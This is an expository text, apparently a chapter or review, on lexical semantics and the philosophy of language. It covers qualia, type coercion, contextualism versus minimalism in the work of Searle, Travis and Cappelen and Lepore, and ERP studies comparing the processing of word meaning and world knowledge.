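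Adjectives can pick out single qualia too. "Good" in "good knife" normally applies to the knife's purpose, so a good knife cuts well, while "wooden" applies to the material. "Fake" and "stone" change several qualia at once. Guillermo Del Pinal (2015) added a fifth quale for what a typical member of the kind looks like. On this account, "fake gun" keeps the appearance of a gun and replaces the rest of the entry. Its purpose, for instance, becomes passing for a gun. A stone lion keeps a lion's appearance but is not an animal, and unlike a real lion it has a maker and a purpose.

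The semanticist Barbara Partee (2010) offered a simpler explanation, in which listeners widen "lion" to include likenesses of lions, and "stone" then selects the ones made of stone. Hogeweg and Vicente accept that this picks out the right objects but think it is incomplete, because the other changes in meaning are also regular and words added to the phrase can depend on them. In "a clumsy stone lion", for example, "clumsy" may describe how the lion was carved, which requires the phrase to imply a sculptor.

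Qualia structures are one answer to Bolinger's complaint that there is no natural point at which to stop adding facts to a dictionary entry. Pustejovsky includes only the facts that answer four questions, so the lexicon records that books are for reading but not the price of paper. This is the right place to stop only if those four answers are enough.

### Thin meanings and fine-grained types

Qualia structures are an example of **rich** lexical meanings, which contain detailed information about things. Other linguists prefer **thin** ones. Beth Levin and Malka Rappaport Hovav have argued that the meaning of a verb includes only the abstract information that affects its grammar. For "break" they use a schema like this:

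[CAUSE [BECOME [BROKEN]]]

The entry for "break" contains the schema "something causes something else to become broken". This schema explains why the verb occurs both in "John broke the glass" and in "The glass broke", which keeps the change but omits the cause. The entry leaves out how glass shatters and how a broken radio differs from a broken leg, because these details don't affect the grammatical pattern. Nouns can have similar grammatical features. Spanish puts "a" before the object in "Juan vio a María" ("Juan saw María") because María is a person, so Spanish grammar needs to distinguish people from things.

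On a thin view of word meaning, the entry for "book" doesn't include reading, so readers of "begin the book" must get that activity from somewhere else. Roberto de Almeida and Veena Dwivedi (2008) proposed that "begin" has an unpronounced slot for an activity, which the context fills. Readers would then have no mismatch to repair. According to Hogeweg and Vicente, most experiments suggest that readers do make a repair, though it is less clear how.

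Nicholas Asher's *Lexical Meaning in Context* (2011) represents the details of word meaning in a hierarchy of types. Formal semantics has traditionally used very general types, such as one for things and one for truth values. Asher adds types such as "food", "animal" and "container", so that a bottle is a physical object and, more specifically, a container. "Drink" requires an object of a drinkable type, so "the bottle" clashes with it during composition, before anyone considers who John is or what he was probably doing. Asher's types resemble Katz and Fodor's semantic markers, except that a clash between types can lead to a reinterpretation instead of an anomaly.

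Some nouns belong to more than one type at once. In "The book is heavy and interesting", "heavy" describes the physical object and "interesting" describes the contents, yet the sentence sounds natural. By contrast, "Arthur and his driving licence expired yesterday" is a joke, because "expired" has to have two unrelated senses at once. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have used nouns like "book" to argue for thin meanings. "School" can refer to a building, an institution and a daily activity in one sentence. Since no single thing is all three, they conclude that the word doesn't stand for anything in the world and only connects a sound with concepts. Asher and Pustejovsky instead give such nouns a compound type, which for "book" combines "physical object" and "information". Asher takes a book to be one thing that people can think of in either way.

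### Drinking the bottle and putting down the beer

If readers detect a mismatch in "drank the bottle" and repair it, the repair might require extra processing. Petra Schumacher (2013) looked for signs of this processing in event-related potentials, which are small changes in the brain's electrical activity that scalp electrodes record as a person reads a word. She compared two opposite shifts in meaning. In "John drank the whole bottle", the name of a container refers to its contents. In "John put the beer on the table", the name of a drink refers to the glass or can that holds it.

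"Beer" produced the same brain response whether it referred to the drink or to its container. When "bottle" referred to its contents, however, Schumacher found a late positivity, a positive voltage that comes relatively late after the word. Schumacher interpreted this as a sign of the extra processing needed for reconceptualization, in which a reader first understands the bottle as a container and then has to think of it as a drink. The shift for "beer" takes little effort, perhaps because a drink has to be in something, so the idea of a container is already available. The idea of a drink may be less available for "bottle" because a bottle can be empty.

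The same asymmetry appears in longer sentences. "The beer is on the table and tastes bad by now" sounds normal, whereas "Mary drank the whole bottle and dropped it" is awkward because the reader has to shift from the drink back to the container. Steven Frisson and Lyn Frazier (2005) similarly found that readers shifted more easily from beer as a substance to a portion of beer than from "rabbit" the animal to "rabbit" the meat.

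These results make it hard to maintain that "bottle" has a vague meaning that covers glass and contents equally, because then neither use should take more effort to understand than the other. Readers seem to start from a container and move to a drink, which requires categories about as fine as Asher's. But the results don't show that these categories are part of the word's meaning. A reader whose entry for "bottle" only pointed to general knowledge about bottles would also start from the container and do the same work to reach the drink.

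Hogeweg (2019) tested the thin view more directly with phrases such as "stone lion". On one version of that view, readers combine the sparse meanings of the two words before filling in details that suit the result, so they should never think of roaring, which suits a lion but not a stone one. Hogeweg found that "lion" did activate the idea of roaring at first, which counts against this order of events. But Hogeweg also looked for signs that readers then suppressed the irrelevant idea and found none, so Hogeweg and Vicente call the results basically indecisive.

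### Rabbit hutches in the corpus

Pustejovsky wanted the theory to explain how people use words creatively in new contexts. *Generative Lexicon Meets Corpus Data* (Kilgarriff, 2001) tested this on a sample from a large collection of real text. Kilgarriff picked out the nonstandard uses, meaning those that didn't match a literal reading of any of the word's dictionary definitions, and found that Pustejovsky's rules could not produce most of them.

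Kilgarriff's *Word Senses*, a later chapter, shows more clearly what readers need instead. It recounts a study of this kind with seven words, including "onion", "rabbit", "sack" and "modest", and about two hundred examples of each. Professional lexicographers had assigned dictionary senses to the examples, and Kilgarriff examined the ones on which they had disagreed. One example described the new architecture of Alpine France as "stacked rabbit hutches reaching into the sky". To understand this, a reader has to know that hutches are small boxes and that people call a flat a rabbit hutch to complain that it is cramped. A qualia structure would record that the purpose of a hutch is to house rabbits, which doesn't explain the complaint.

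Kilgarriff could not say whether the knowledge needed to understand nonstandard uses of words was about words or about the world. For "rabbit hutch", it could be the fact that cramped buildings are like the places where rabbits live, or the fact that the phrase can refer to a cramped building. To understand "Santa Claus Ridley pulled another doubtful gift from his sack", readers need to know about Santa Claus, and it also helps to have seen other people mockingly called Santa Claus. Nearly all the nonstandard uses built on earlier uses that readers had probably met, and a familiar combination of words prompted the new reading more often than a single word did. Kilgarriff concluded that any theory that depends on separating lexical from general knowledge "will founder".

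This is strong evidence against qualia as a general theory of novel word use. Lindén (2005) makes the point in the chapter *Word Senses* by comparing a generative lexicon to a computer program. The lexicon is more flexible and consistent than a list of senses, but it covers only the uses that somebody has programmed into it, intentionally or not.

The corpus test is weaker evidence about coercion. In "Sarah began the book", the book is an ordinary book, and a lexicographer would probably assign it an ordinary dictionary sense. Sentences like this would therefore hardly ever count as nonstandard, however often people write them. Pustejovsky and Jezek studied cases like this, where a verb occurs in real text with an object of the wrong type. They argue that counting which words occur together cannot explain how readers reconcile the verb with its object, and that a lexicon needs rules for adjusting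 types in context. Their argument supports having some coercion rule, but Kilgarriff's examples suggest that four facts per noun are too few to supply it.

### Why neither side wins

Some ordinary phrases are also hard to explain with qualia. Dogs have no telic quale, since nobody designed them for a purpose, but people readily talk about good dogs and bad dogs. A fast dog is one that runs fast, although running is not what dogs are for. "Began the book" can mean began binding it if the subject is a bookbinder, or began correcting it if the subject is a proofreader. In Alessandra Zarcone's (2014) experiments on sentences with "begin", readers paused to find an event, as the coercion account predicts, but showed no preference for events in the noun's qualia over others that suited what they knew about the object.

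Some linguists responded by moving information out of the lexicon. Sebastian Bücking and Claudia Maienborn (2019) warned that the lexical system could collapse if it had to include all the world knowledge needed for a phrase like "fast book". In their theory, an adjective's entry specifies what kind of thing the adjective can apply to and how world knowledge may fill in what the phrase leaves out, but it doesn't contain that knowledge. The entry is still needed to explain why similar adjectives can combine differently with the same noun. In German, "schnelle Pilzsuppe" (quick mushroom soup) can mean soup that somebody made quickly, but "flinke Pilzsuppe" (nimble mushroom soup) can't mean soup that somebody made nimbly. Cooks can be nimble as well as quick, so world knowledge doesn't explain this difference, and at least part of it must come from the two adjectives.

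Other theories leave even less of this adjustment to the lexicon. Falkum (2015) contrasts accounts on which rules in the lexicon generate a word's related senses with accounts on which listeners infer them from context, word by word. Reinhard Blutner's theory, one of the second kind, combines very sparse word meanings with general principles of reasoning. On this theory, "The tractor is pumped up" is an odd way to say that the tyres are pumped up because listeners first apply the description to the bodywork, which is more noticeable than the tyres but can't be pumped up. Hogeweg and Vicente object that Blutner has no general way of deciding which part is the most noticeable.

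Zarcone, by contrast, proposed that a noun activates everything a reader knows about the object, and that the reader then picks the event that fits best. Louise McNally and Gemma Boleda (2017) also wanted richer entries, partly because of colours. A red apple is red on the outside and a red watermelon on the inside, and a constitutive quale that lists skin and flesh doesn't show which of them "red" applies to. McNally and Boleda proposed representing a word by the contexts in which it occurs in a large body of text. They used this only for default readings. We can call a brown box "the red box" if we already know that it contains red things, but that reading depends on the particular box and not on the meanings of the words. Charles Travis's example of leaves that someone has painted green raises a similar difficulty.

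Hogeweg and Vicente don't think the evidence decides between these positions. Readers clearly use detailed knowledge to work out what "began the book" or "stone lion" contributes to the truth of a sentence. If composition operates on word meanings, those meanings must be detailed. But relevance theorists, who give inference a large role in communication, and philosophers such as François Recanati hold that people combine the concepts they reach through the words rather than the words' own meanings. On this view, the same knowledge enters the sentence from outside the lexicon, so any experiment that shows readers using it is compatible with both theories.

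Simplicity doesn't decide between rich and thin accounts of word meaning either. Rich accounts seem to store the same information twice, once with the word "book" and once with everything else people know about books. Thin accounts add a sparse representation between the word and that knowledge, and it is unclear what this representation does. One could avoid both problems by connecting words directly to world knowledge, with no lexical meaning in between. A very rich theory and a very thin one would both take this position, and Hogeweg and Vicente suspect that the two may be impossible to tell apart. Unless one accepts Hobbs's view that the boundary between word meaning and world knowledge is a choice of research strategy, intermediate theories need a principled place to draw it, and nobody has found one.

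They are more confident that one kind of thin theory faces a problem, the kind that limits word meaning to what affects grammar. Such a theory can leave out world knowledge only if a verb's grammar doesn't depend on it. But the grammatical patterns the theory was meant to explain vary with the things a sentence is about. "John broke the glass" can become "The glass broke", but "John broke the law" can't become "The law broke". "The farmer blossomed the fruit trees" is bad English, yet "Early summer heat blossomed fruit trees across the valley" is acceptable. "The days lengthened" is fine, but "The skirt lengthened" is not. Levin and Rappaport Hovav themselves accept that the patterns "also depend on properties of the event" a sentence describes.

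A defender of the thin theory can answer some of these examples. Breaking a law means violating it, which leaves the law unchanged, so this may be a separate sense of "break" with its own schema. The same reply doesn't work for "lengthen", which means to become longer or to make something longer, for both days and skirts. People know that days lengthen on their own but that someone has to lengthen a skirt, and they don't learn this by learning English.

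## How much a sentence means without a context

Most formal semantics assumes that the meanings of a sentence's words, together with how those meanings adjust when they combine, are enough to fix when the sentence is true. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, calls this the Determination View. On this view, anyone who knows English knows that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, without knowing who wrote the sentence or why.

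Some sentences obviously need a context. "I am English" is true if John says it and John is English, and false if Paul says it and Paul is Welsh. This is compatible with the Determination View, because the meaning of "I" includes the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. Hearers also need context to choose between senses of an ambiguous word. In *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, Cappelen and Lepore ask whether an English sentence has truth conditions once the meanings of its words and the rules for combining them are specified, ambiguity and vagueness are removed, and the reference of each referring expression is fixed. The philosophers John Searle and Charles Travis hold that no English sentence does. Cappelen and Lepore hold that nobody has shown this.

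### Cutting grass and cutting cake

Searle compared "Bill cut the grass" with "Sally cut the cake". "Cut" is literal in both, and Searle denied that it is ambiguous. Yet someone told to cut the grass who stabs it with a knife has not obeyed, and neither has someone told to cut the cake who runs a lawnmower over it. The nouns alone don't determine the right kind of cutting, even if a noun can supply an activity, as "book" supplies reading in Pustejovsky's theory. On a turf farm that sells grass in strips, slicing the grass into strips is cutting it, so the right kind of cutting depends on the practice as well as the words.

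Searle (1978), in *Literal Meaning*, argues that even "The cat is on the mat" depends on background assumptions. If the cat and the mat were floating in outer space, far from any source of gravity, they could touch in the usual way, but no direction would be up, so it would be unclear why the cat should be on the mat rather than the mat on the cat. Restricting the sentence to places with gravity wouldn't solve the problem, because astronauts who watched cats and mats drift past their window, always in one of two positions, could sensibly use it to report which position they saw. Gravity isn't sufficient either, since on Earth invisible wires might hold up the cat so that it touches the mat without pressing on it.

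Searle called the things that speakers take for granted in such cases **background assumptions**. Unlike presuppositions, they don't come from particular words in the sentence. A customer who says "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes" assumes that the steak will not arrive encased in concrete, but no word in the sentence produces that assumption. Recanati finds three properties in Searle's examples. Every utterance depends on an indefinite number of background assumptions. Changing them changes the conditions under which the utterance seems true. Writing them into the sentence takes more words, which depend on further assumptions.

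The last of these properties starts a regress, and it conflicts with a principle that Searle had defended in 1969, "whatever can be meant can be said". Jerrold Katz, Fodor's co-author on the dictionary theory, held a similar principle. He thought that a speaker who says "Thank God, he's gone" could have used a longer sentence that identified the man and the room, and leaves these to context only for brevity. If Searle is right about the background, no sentence is long enough to remove the need for context. Searle denied the conflict, but Recanati answers that the denial works only on a weaker reading of the principle, that speakers can always state directly what they would otherwise hint. For example, the assistant who said that Maria had managed to park outside the bakery could have said "The flour is here", although that sentence depends on a background too.

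### Painted leaves

In Travis's best-known example, a woman called Pia has a Japanese maple with russet leaves. She thinks leaves ought to be green, so she paints them and says "The leaves are green." Travis counts this as true. A botanist then phones, looking for green leaves for a study of their chemistry, and Pia says again that the leaves are green. This time, according to Travis, she says something false, although neither the leaves nor the meanings of the words have changed.

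Travis (1996), in *Meaning's Role in Truth*, makes the same argument with a squash ball, which flattens into an ovoid as it rebounds. "The ball is round" is false as an answer to someone who wants to know what shape squash balls take as they rebound, but true as an answer to someone who has never seen the game, sees only a blur, and wonders whether the ball is like a small rugby ball. On Travis's account, the meaning of "is round" makes it a phrase for speaking of being round, but the concept of being round leaves open whether a briefly squashed ball qualifies.

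Travis argues that whether it is true to call such a ball round depends on the occasion on which the speaker does so. He calls this **occasion-sensitivity**, and thinks that nearly every sentence about the physical world has it. He rejects two other answers. If there were no fact of the matter, nobody could say anything true or false by calling the ball round, yet people do. If the answer depended on how the person judging the statement viewed roundness, two people could disagree about one statement and both be right, which Travis thinks is impossible.

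*A contextualist challenge* (Beyer, 2015) shows how little a sentence means without background knowledge. If a speaker says "This is red" of the only object in a closed box, and we don't know what kind of object it is, the reference of "this" is fixed but we can't tell what would make the statement true. As the philosopher Ran Lahav pointed out, a bird is red if most of its plumage is naturally red, even if someone has painted it white, whereas a kitchen table is red if someone has painted its top red.

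All this relies on readers sharing Travis's verdicts. Travis holds that the truth of an utterance depends on how a reasonable judge would understand it on that occasion, and that we are usually such judges ourselves. Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, doubts that we can always tell. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a man who drives over a child's go-cart while hurrying to quell a riot. Austin had little doubt that the man did it intentionally but not deliberately. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla gave people the story with Austin's comment, with a comment that swapped the two words, or with no comment. Swapping the words reversed people's judgements, and without a comment their judgements didn't match Austin's. Travis likewise tells readers which utterance is true, and the wording can differ between the two halves of an example. In one,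 Hugo is talking about painted plaster walls. He says "The walls are beige" while choosing a rug, but "They're beige" to an official looking for walls that give off poison gas.

These are reasons to design the examples better, as Hansen goes on to do, but the effect itself seems real. In *Experimenting on Contextualism* (2013), Hansen and Chemla tested more careful versions of many such cases, including some with "green", and found that changing the context changed whether people judged a sentence true.

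### Breakfast and rain on four accounts

There are four main accounts of such cases, and the sentences "I've had breakfast" and "It's raining" show where they differ. A host offers toast at nine in the morning, and a guest who had breakfast yesterday but has eaten nothing today replies, "I've had breakfast." The guest has certainly misled the host, but has the guest said anything false?

H. P. Grice belonged partly to the logicians who treated language as a formal system and partly to the Oxford philosophers who studied its everyday use. Recanati's *Literal Meaning* reports him saying that he had "one foot in each of the two camps". In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice separated **what is said** from **implicature**, which is the rest of what the speaker conveys. To know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", one must know English and also who "he" is, when the speaker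 said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. Strictly applied, this distinction makes the guest's remark true, because the guest has had breakfast at some time in the past. The remark also implicates that the guest had breakfast today, which is false.

In 1986 the philosopher John Perry used "It's raining" to raise the difficulty. His son said it in Palo Alto, and Perry could not decide whether it was true without a place, but no word in the sentence stood for one. Perry called the place an **unarticulated constituent** of what his son said. A strict Gricean could reply that the son said only that it was raining somewhere, but that is practically always true and would not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

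Recanati and other **contextualists** conclude that context contributes to what is said even where no word calls for it, which Recanati calls free enrichment. Relevance theorists such as Robyn Carston, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson similarly hold that grammar gives a hearer only a fragment of a thought and the hearer infers the rest. Carston adds that the linguistic contribution to the thought ranges from almost all of it to very little. On these accounts the guest has said "I've had breakfast today", which is false, and Perry's son has said that it was raining in Palo Alto.

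**Minimalists** such as Emma Borg, and Cappelen and Lepore, exclude such additions from the truth conditions of sentences. For Cappelen and Lepore, "It's raining" is true if and only if it's raining, and semantics adds nothing further. They accept that people can use a sentence to say much more than it means, but deny that this matters to the study of truth conditions. On this view, the guest uttered a true sentence but told the host something false.

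Jason Stanley's *Context and Logical Form* (2000) offers a way to keep the contextualists' verdicts without free enrichment. On Stanley's account, "it rains" contains a **hidden variable** for the place, which speakers don't pronounce. Its reference changes with the context, much as the reference of "I" changes with the speaker. His evidence is that other words can control this variable. "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains" most naturally means that it rains wherever John is smoking at the time. Stanley argued that if "every time" makes the place vary, the grammar of "it rains" must contain something for it to act on. Similarly, in "Whenever Ann phones, I've had breakfast", the relevant day changes with Ann's calls.

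| Account | The guest who last had breakfast yesterday | The place in "It's raining" |
|---|---|---|
| Grice, strictly applied | says something true and implicates something false | is not part of what is said |
| Contextualism | says something false | comes from context, though no part of the sentence calls for it |
| Minimalism | utters a true sentence and also tells the host something false | is not part of the sentence's truth conditions |
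| Hidden variables | utters a sentence that is false on this occasion | is the value of a silent variable |

Recanati calls Stanley's inference the "binding fallacy". A phrase like "every time John lights a cigarette" may add a place to the sentence, so "It's raining" by itself need not contain one. Recanati imagines a country where rain has become so rare that the authorities have put rain detectors everywhere. A bell rings in the control room, and the weatherman next door shouts "It's raining!" without having any particular place in mind. If that is a complete statement, the grammar doesn't force speakers to supply a place. A defender of hidden variables can still say that the variable here stands for the whole country.

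Accounts that use hidden variables also need many of them. Hansen once proposed three for colour adjectives alone, to cover the ways something can count as green. Hogeweg and Vicente object that this misses what colours have in common with other properties. "This dog is dangerous" can be true of the dog in its present situation but not of its nature, just as "green" can be true of a leaf's painted surface but not of the leaf itself. Hogeweg and Vicente prefer to explain the leaf example through detailed noun meanings like those described in the previous section.

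### What the regress proves

Many contextualists think that only some sentences are incomplete without a context. "Steel isn't strong enough" seems incomplete because it doesn't specify what the steel isn't strong enough for, while "Steel isn't strong enough to support the roof" seems complete. Cappelen and Lepore think there is no principled way to draw this line. The longer sentence also leaves questions open, such as how long the steel must support the roof, whether it must do so above 390 degrees, and whether a tiny piece must be enough. They argue that anyone who calls the short sentence incomplete because it leaves a question open should say the same of the long one, and so should agree with Searle and Travis that all sentences are incomplete.

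Cappelen and Lepore use the same questions against Searle and Travis. If a sentence has truth conditions only when it settles every question of the form "would it be true if ...?", then no utterance in a context has truth conditions either, because the context won't settle, for example, whether steel is strong enough at every temperature. But Searle and Travis agree that utterances are often true. So a statement can have truth conditions and leave many questions open, and the regress doesn't show that sentences lack truth conditions. It does show that nobody can write out in advance everything speakers rely on. Bar-Hillel made nearly the same point about machines when he argued that no store of facts could be complete.

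Borg answers a stranger example, "John cut the sun", in a similar way. Beyer's *Two kinds of knowledge about truth conditions* describes the disagreement this way. Searle's supporters say that we have no clear idea what it would be to cut the sun, so the words and grammar don't give the sentence a definite content. Borg replies that someone who knows what "cut" means and what "John" and "the sun" refer to knows that the sentence is true if John has cut the sun, but has no idea how to find out whether he has. This reply works well for the sun but helps less with the cake. A minimalist has to say whether running a mower over a cake cuts it, and either answer seems to come from something other than the meaning of "cut".

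Examples in which a sentence's truth shifts between contexts are a stronger challenge to minimalism than the regress is. Travis uses "Smith weighs 80kg". Smith has been dieting, and the scales showed 80 kilograms this morning before breakfast. When a friend at work uses the sentence to announce Smith's success, it is true, although Smith has since eaten lunch and is wearing a heavy overcoat. At the same moment, Smith is about to step into a lift that can carry only another 80 kilograms. Said there, the sentence is false, and relying on it could kill someone.

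Cappelen and Lepore reply that nobody has described a case in which "Smith weighs 80kg" is true and Smith doesn't weigh 80 kilograms. But they say that he does when asked about the office, and that he doesn't when asked about the lift. He is the same man at the same time in the same overcoat, so their own use of "weighs 80kg" has shifted between the two answers. Similarly, everyone who says "'I am hungry' is true if and only if I am hungry" says something true, but this doesn't show that "I" always refers to the same person. Cappelen and Lepore foresee this complaint and answer that, if every true use of a sentence can be matched in this way, their opponents have no sound argument that its truth conditions change. This seems too quick, because the matching works only if the person doing it is in the right context.

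Cappelen and Lepore have a better argument against Travis's remark that "The leaves are green" is true because the leaves *counted* as green on that occasion. If Travis is right, there is a general rule, on which "Smith weighs 80 kg" is true in a context if and only if Smith counts in that context as weighing 80 kg. Cappelen and Lepore see no reason to deny that speakers know this rule by knowing English, and they are probably right. Accepting this is a real concession for Travis. But nobody can apply the rule without knowing about diets and lifts. So sentence meaning may determine truth conditions in this thin sense, though someone who knew only the language still couldn't tell whether the sentence was true of Smith, even after weighing him in every state of dress.

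### Is a minimal meaning any use?

When the guest says "I've had breakfast", neither guest nor host thinks about whether the guest has *ever* had breakfast. Contextualists ask why a theory should contain a proposition that nobody entertains. One answer is that hearers need something to reason from, but in relevance theory they already have the fragment of meaning that grammar supplies, and it isn't obvious why that fragment has to be true or false.

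People sometimes have only the sentence to go on. If Katz and Fodor's anonymous letter contained only "I've had breakfast", its readers would all understand a good deal, and the same things, without knowing who wrote it or when. Lawyers and pedants also fall back on the bare sentence when a speaker protests at being misunderstood. These cases show that people share sentence meanings and can appeal to them, but not that a sentence's meaning is a complete proposition. Readers of a letter that says only "It's raining" might agree about its meaning without knowing where or when it would have to be raining for the sentence to be true.

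Entailment depends on when two sentences are true, but it doesn't require minimal propositions, because it is enough to keep the context the same for both sentences. "Sally cut the cake" entails "Sally cut something" whatever counts as cutting, provided that the same thing counts in both. An inference goes wrong only when the standard changes partway through, as it would if the botanist collected Pia's leaves because of her first remark about them.

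Others give up truth conditions for sentences but keep the idea that meanings combine by rule. In *Responses to comments on Conjoining Meanings*, Pietroski argues that a sentence's meaning is an instruction for building a concept out of simpler ones. The word "window" gives access to a family of concepts, including a hole in a wall, a pane of glass and a gap in a bank counter. Which of them a hearer uses is a matter of language use, not grammar. Pietroski treats the claim that sentences have truth conditions as a hypothesis, not an observed fact. He tests it with "My favorite sentence isn't true", which is his favourite sentence. If it is true exactly when his favourite sentence isn't true, then it is true exactly when it isn't true, which is a contradiction.

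### Devitt's objection

Michael Devitt accuses many contextualists of confusing what makes an utterance mean what it does with how a hearer finds out what it means. He holds that the speaker determines the meaning in producing the utterance, and that the hearer's reasoning is relevant only to discovering it. *A methodological flaw* (Devitt 2019) defends the charge against Kepa Korta and John Perry, who had denied making this mistake.

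Devitt disagrees with Korta and Perry about "Grice's circle", a problem Stephen Levinson described in 2000. In Grice's account, hearers work out implicatures from what is said. But to find out what is said, they must resolve ambiguities and references, which seems to take the same kind of reasoning. So what is said appears both to determine implicatures and to be determined by them. Devitt replies that this argument uses "determine" in two senses. Hearers may need inference to discover what is said, but what is said does not itself depend on that inference. Korta and Perry answer that they only ever meant discovery. In that case, Devitt says, there is no circle, because the hearer first infers what the speaker said and then uses the result to infer what the speaker implicated.

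Devitt has the better argument here, but the objection applies to fewer contextualists than it might seem to. Devitt accepts Perry's unarticulated constituents, and the disagreement is over what fixes them. If two people on the telephone know that it is morning in Palo Alto and evening in London, and the one in Palo Alto says "It's exactly 11 A.M.", the other will assume that this is the time in Palo Alto. For Devitt, the remark would still be about London if the speaker had London in mind. So contextualists who say that the speaker's intentions supply the missing place have not confused what fixes the content of an utterance with how a hearer works it out. Devitt acknowledges that contextualists often do say this. Travis hasn't confused the two questions either, but deliberately gives them the same answer by making truth depend on how a reasonable judge would understand the utterance.

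The objection is more damaging to a common argument against minimal meanings, that hearers never have them in mind. If Devitt is right, what a hearer thinks is evidence about understanding but doesn't settle what the sentence means. The same is true of experiments that measure how quickly readers use world knowledge.

### Conventions that look like inferences

Grice, the relevance theorists and the contextualists all suppose that hearers use general principles of reasoning to get from what a sentence means to something else that the speaker meant. Lepore and Matthew Stone reject this view in *Imagination and Convention* (2015). They argue that much of what looks like inference is knowledge of conventions that speakers have to learn with their language.

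On Grice's approach, people who hear "Can you pass the salt?" notice that a question about their abilities would be pointless and infer a request. Lepore and Stone, in *The Breadth of Semantics*, answer critics who hold that people make such requests by a convention of use, separate from meaning. In "If John is there, can you please tell him to call me?", the speaker requests that the hearer pass on the message only if John is there. The request isn't to make it true that John gets the message if he is there, because the hearer could do that by making John leave. The request falls inside the if-clause's scope, as ordinary parts of a sentence's meaning do, so Lepore and Stone count it as meaning. They also count the effect of emphasis as meaning. In "Clyde gave ME the tickets by mistake", the stress on "me" indicates that Clyde's mistake was his choice of recipient.

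Grice illustrated implicature with a driver who has run out of petrol and hears a passer-by say, "There's a gas station around the corner." Grice thought the driver infers that the station is probably open. Lepore and Stone, in *Semantics, coherence, and intentions*, propose instead that English speakers follow a convention in which one person states a problem and the next offers a solution. Rational people in another community might use the same words as a rude refusal to help. On this account, the convention makes the remark a proposed solution, and the driver must imagine how the station could help, perhaps with a can of petrol or a tow.

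Lepore and Stone's appeal to convention works well for requests and emphasis, where the forms differ between languages and learners can get them wrong. It is less convincing when every kind of reply needs its own convention. Asked "Have you mailed that letter?", someone answers "I'm typing it right now", and the other person gathers that the letter hasn't been mailed. Lepore and Stone have no established name for this pattern, so they call it "Transponding", somewhat facetiously, they say. They admit that their account has many gaps, and that philosophers who care mainly about truth conditions will want a narrower semantics.

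Conventions also don't remove the need for world knowledge. In "Amy informed Betsy that she had won the election", English allows "she" to refer to either woman, and a hearer who knows only Betsy was a candidate will choose Betsy. Lepore and Stone accept this, and describe it as choosing between meanings that the language provides. "I've had breakfast" is harder to treat this way. Sperber and Wilson contrasted it with "I've been to Tibet", which has the same tense but covers the speaker's whole life. English may well have a convention that the tense covers some relevant stretch of time, but hearers use their knowledge of how often people eat breakfast and visit Tibet to settle on a day for one and a lifetime for the other.

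## Whether readers process word meaning and world knowledge separately

Hearers who take "I've had breakfast" to mean "I've had breakfast today" use their knowledge of both English and breakfast. In a **two-step model**, they first work out a meaning from the words and grammar alone, and only then relate it to the conversation and their other knowledge. In a **one-step model**, they use every kind of information as soon as they have it. Fodor's sealed-off system for language is a two-step model. The linguist Ray Jackendoff has defended a one-step model, arguing that hearers often can't establish what a word means without using world knowledge.

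The two models predict different effects of mistakes on reading. If readers compute meaning first and then check it against what they know about the world, a misused word should disrupt the first step. A false sentence that uses its words properly should disrupt only the second step, so the effect should appear later and perhaps in a different part of the brain. If there is only one step, both mistakes should disrupt reading at about the same time.

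### Yellow, white and sour trains

Most tests of this prediction measure the **N400**, a negative wave in the brain's electrical response to a word. It begins about 250 milliseconds after the word appears and peaks at around 400. Most words in a sentence produce an N400, but it is larger when a word fits its context badly, as "socks" does in "He spread the warm bread with socks."

In 2004 Peter Hagoort and colleagues in Nijmegen published the experiment that most later work responds to. Thirty Dutch readers saw three kinds of sentence, 40 of each, one word at a time. One sentence was "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", which Dutch people know is true. In the other two versions, "white" or "sour" replaced "yellow". Trains can be white, so only someone who knows the Dutch railways can tell that the "white" version is false. "Sour" violates a selectional restriction, because it normally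 applies to things with a taste.

"White" and "sour" both produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The increase was slightly larger for "sour", but it began at about 300 milliseconds for both words, with no significant difference in onset, and had the same distribution over the scalp. In a brain scanner, both mistakes also raised activity in the left inferior prefrontal cortex. The rhythms of the electrical recording did differ. "Sour" strengthened theta activity, at 4 to 7 cycles a second, while only "white" produced a burst of gamma activity, at around 40 cycles a second. Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers use word meaning and world knowledge at the same time, but that the brain keeps track of which one caused the problem.

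This is good evidence against a separate earlier stage for word meaning, since such a stage should have produced a response to "sour" before any response to "white". It doesn't show that the two kinds of knowledge are the same, and if they were, the different rhythms would need another explanation.

### Repeating the comparison

Some of the Nijmegen sentences had only one likely completion, such as "Germany" in "The fall of the Berlin Wall reunited Germany." A reader who expects "Germany" will find any other word surprising, and that surprise could hide a difference between the two kinds of mistake. Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014), in *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, therefore used sentences whose next word is hard to guess. Eighteen English speakers read versions of "In a jewellery store one can buy bracelets and rings", in which "croissants" made the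 sentence false and "brains" was a misuse of words. Afterwards they marked which sentences they thought were true, so that the analysis could reflect each person's own beliefs.

Brain responses to misused words began to differ from those to correct words at about 150 milliseconds, in a positive wave called the P2 that comes before the N400. Responses to words that made a sentence false did not differ from those to correct words until about 350 milliseconds. Martin and colleagues concluded that readers take some 200 milliseconds longer to notice that a sentence is false than to notice that it makes no literal sense.

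One of their own results makes this hard to accept as it stands. Sentences a reader had marked "don't know" also reduced the P2 over the front of the head, much as the misused words did. A reader who isn't sure what position Maradona played still understands the sentence about it, so the early response can't be a reaction to word meaning alone. There were only about eleven such sentences per reader, so this evidence is weak too.

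Another weakness of the trains experiment is that it compared responses to different words. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016), in *Is there a difference between stripy journeys and stripy ladybirds*, kept the final word the same and changed the subject. Their thirty German readers saw "Zebras are stripy", which is true, "Trousers are stripy", which is true of some trousers, "Ladybirds are stripy", which is false, and "Journeys are stripy", which misuses "stripy". The N400 was smallest for the zebra sentence and largest for the journey sentence. The trousers and ladybird sentences fell in between and did not differ from each other, although only the ladybird sentence is false, so the N400 in this experiment did not depend simply on whether the sentence was true.

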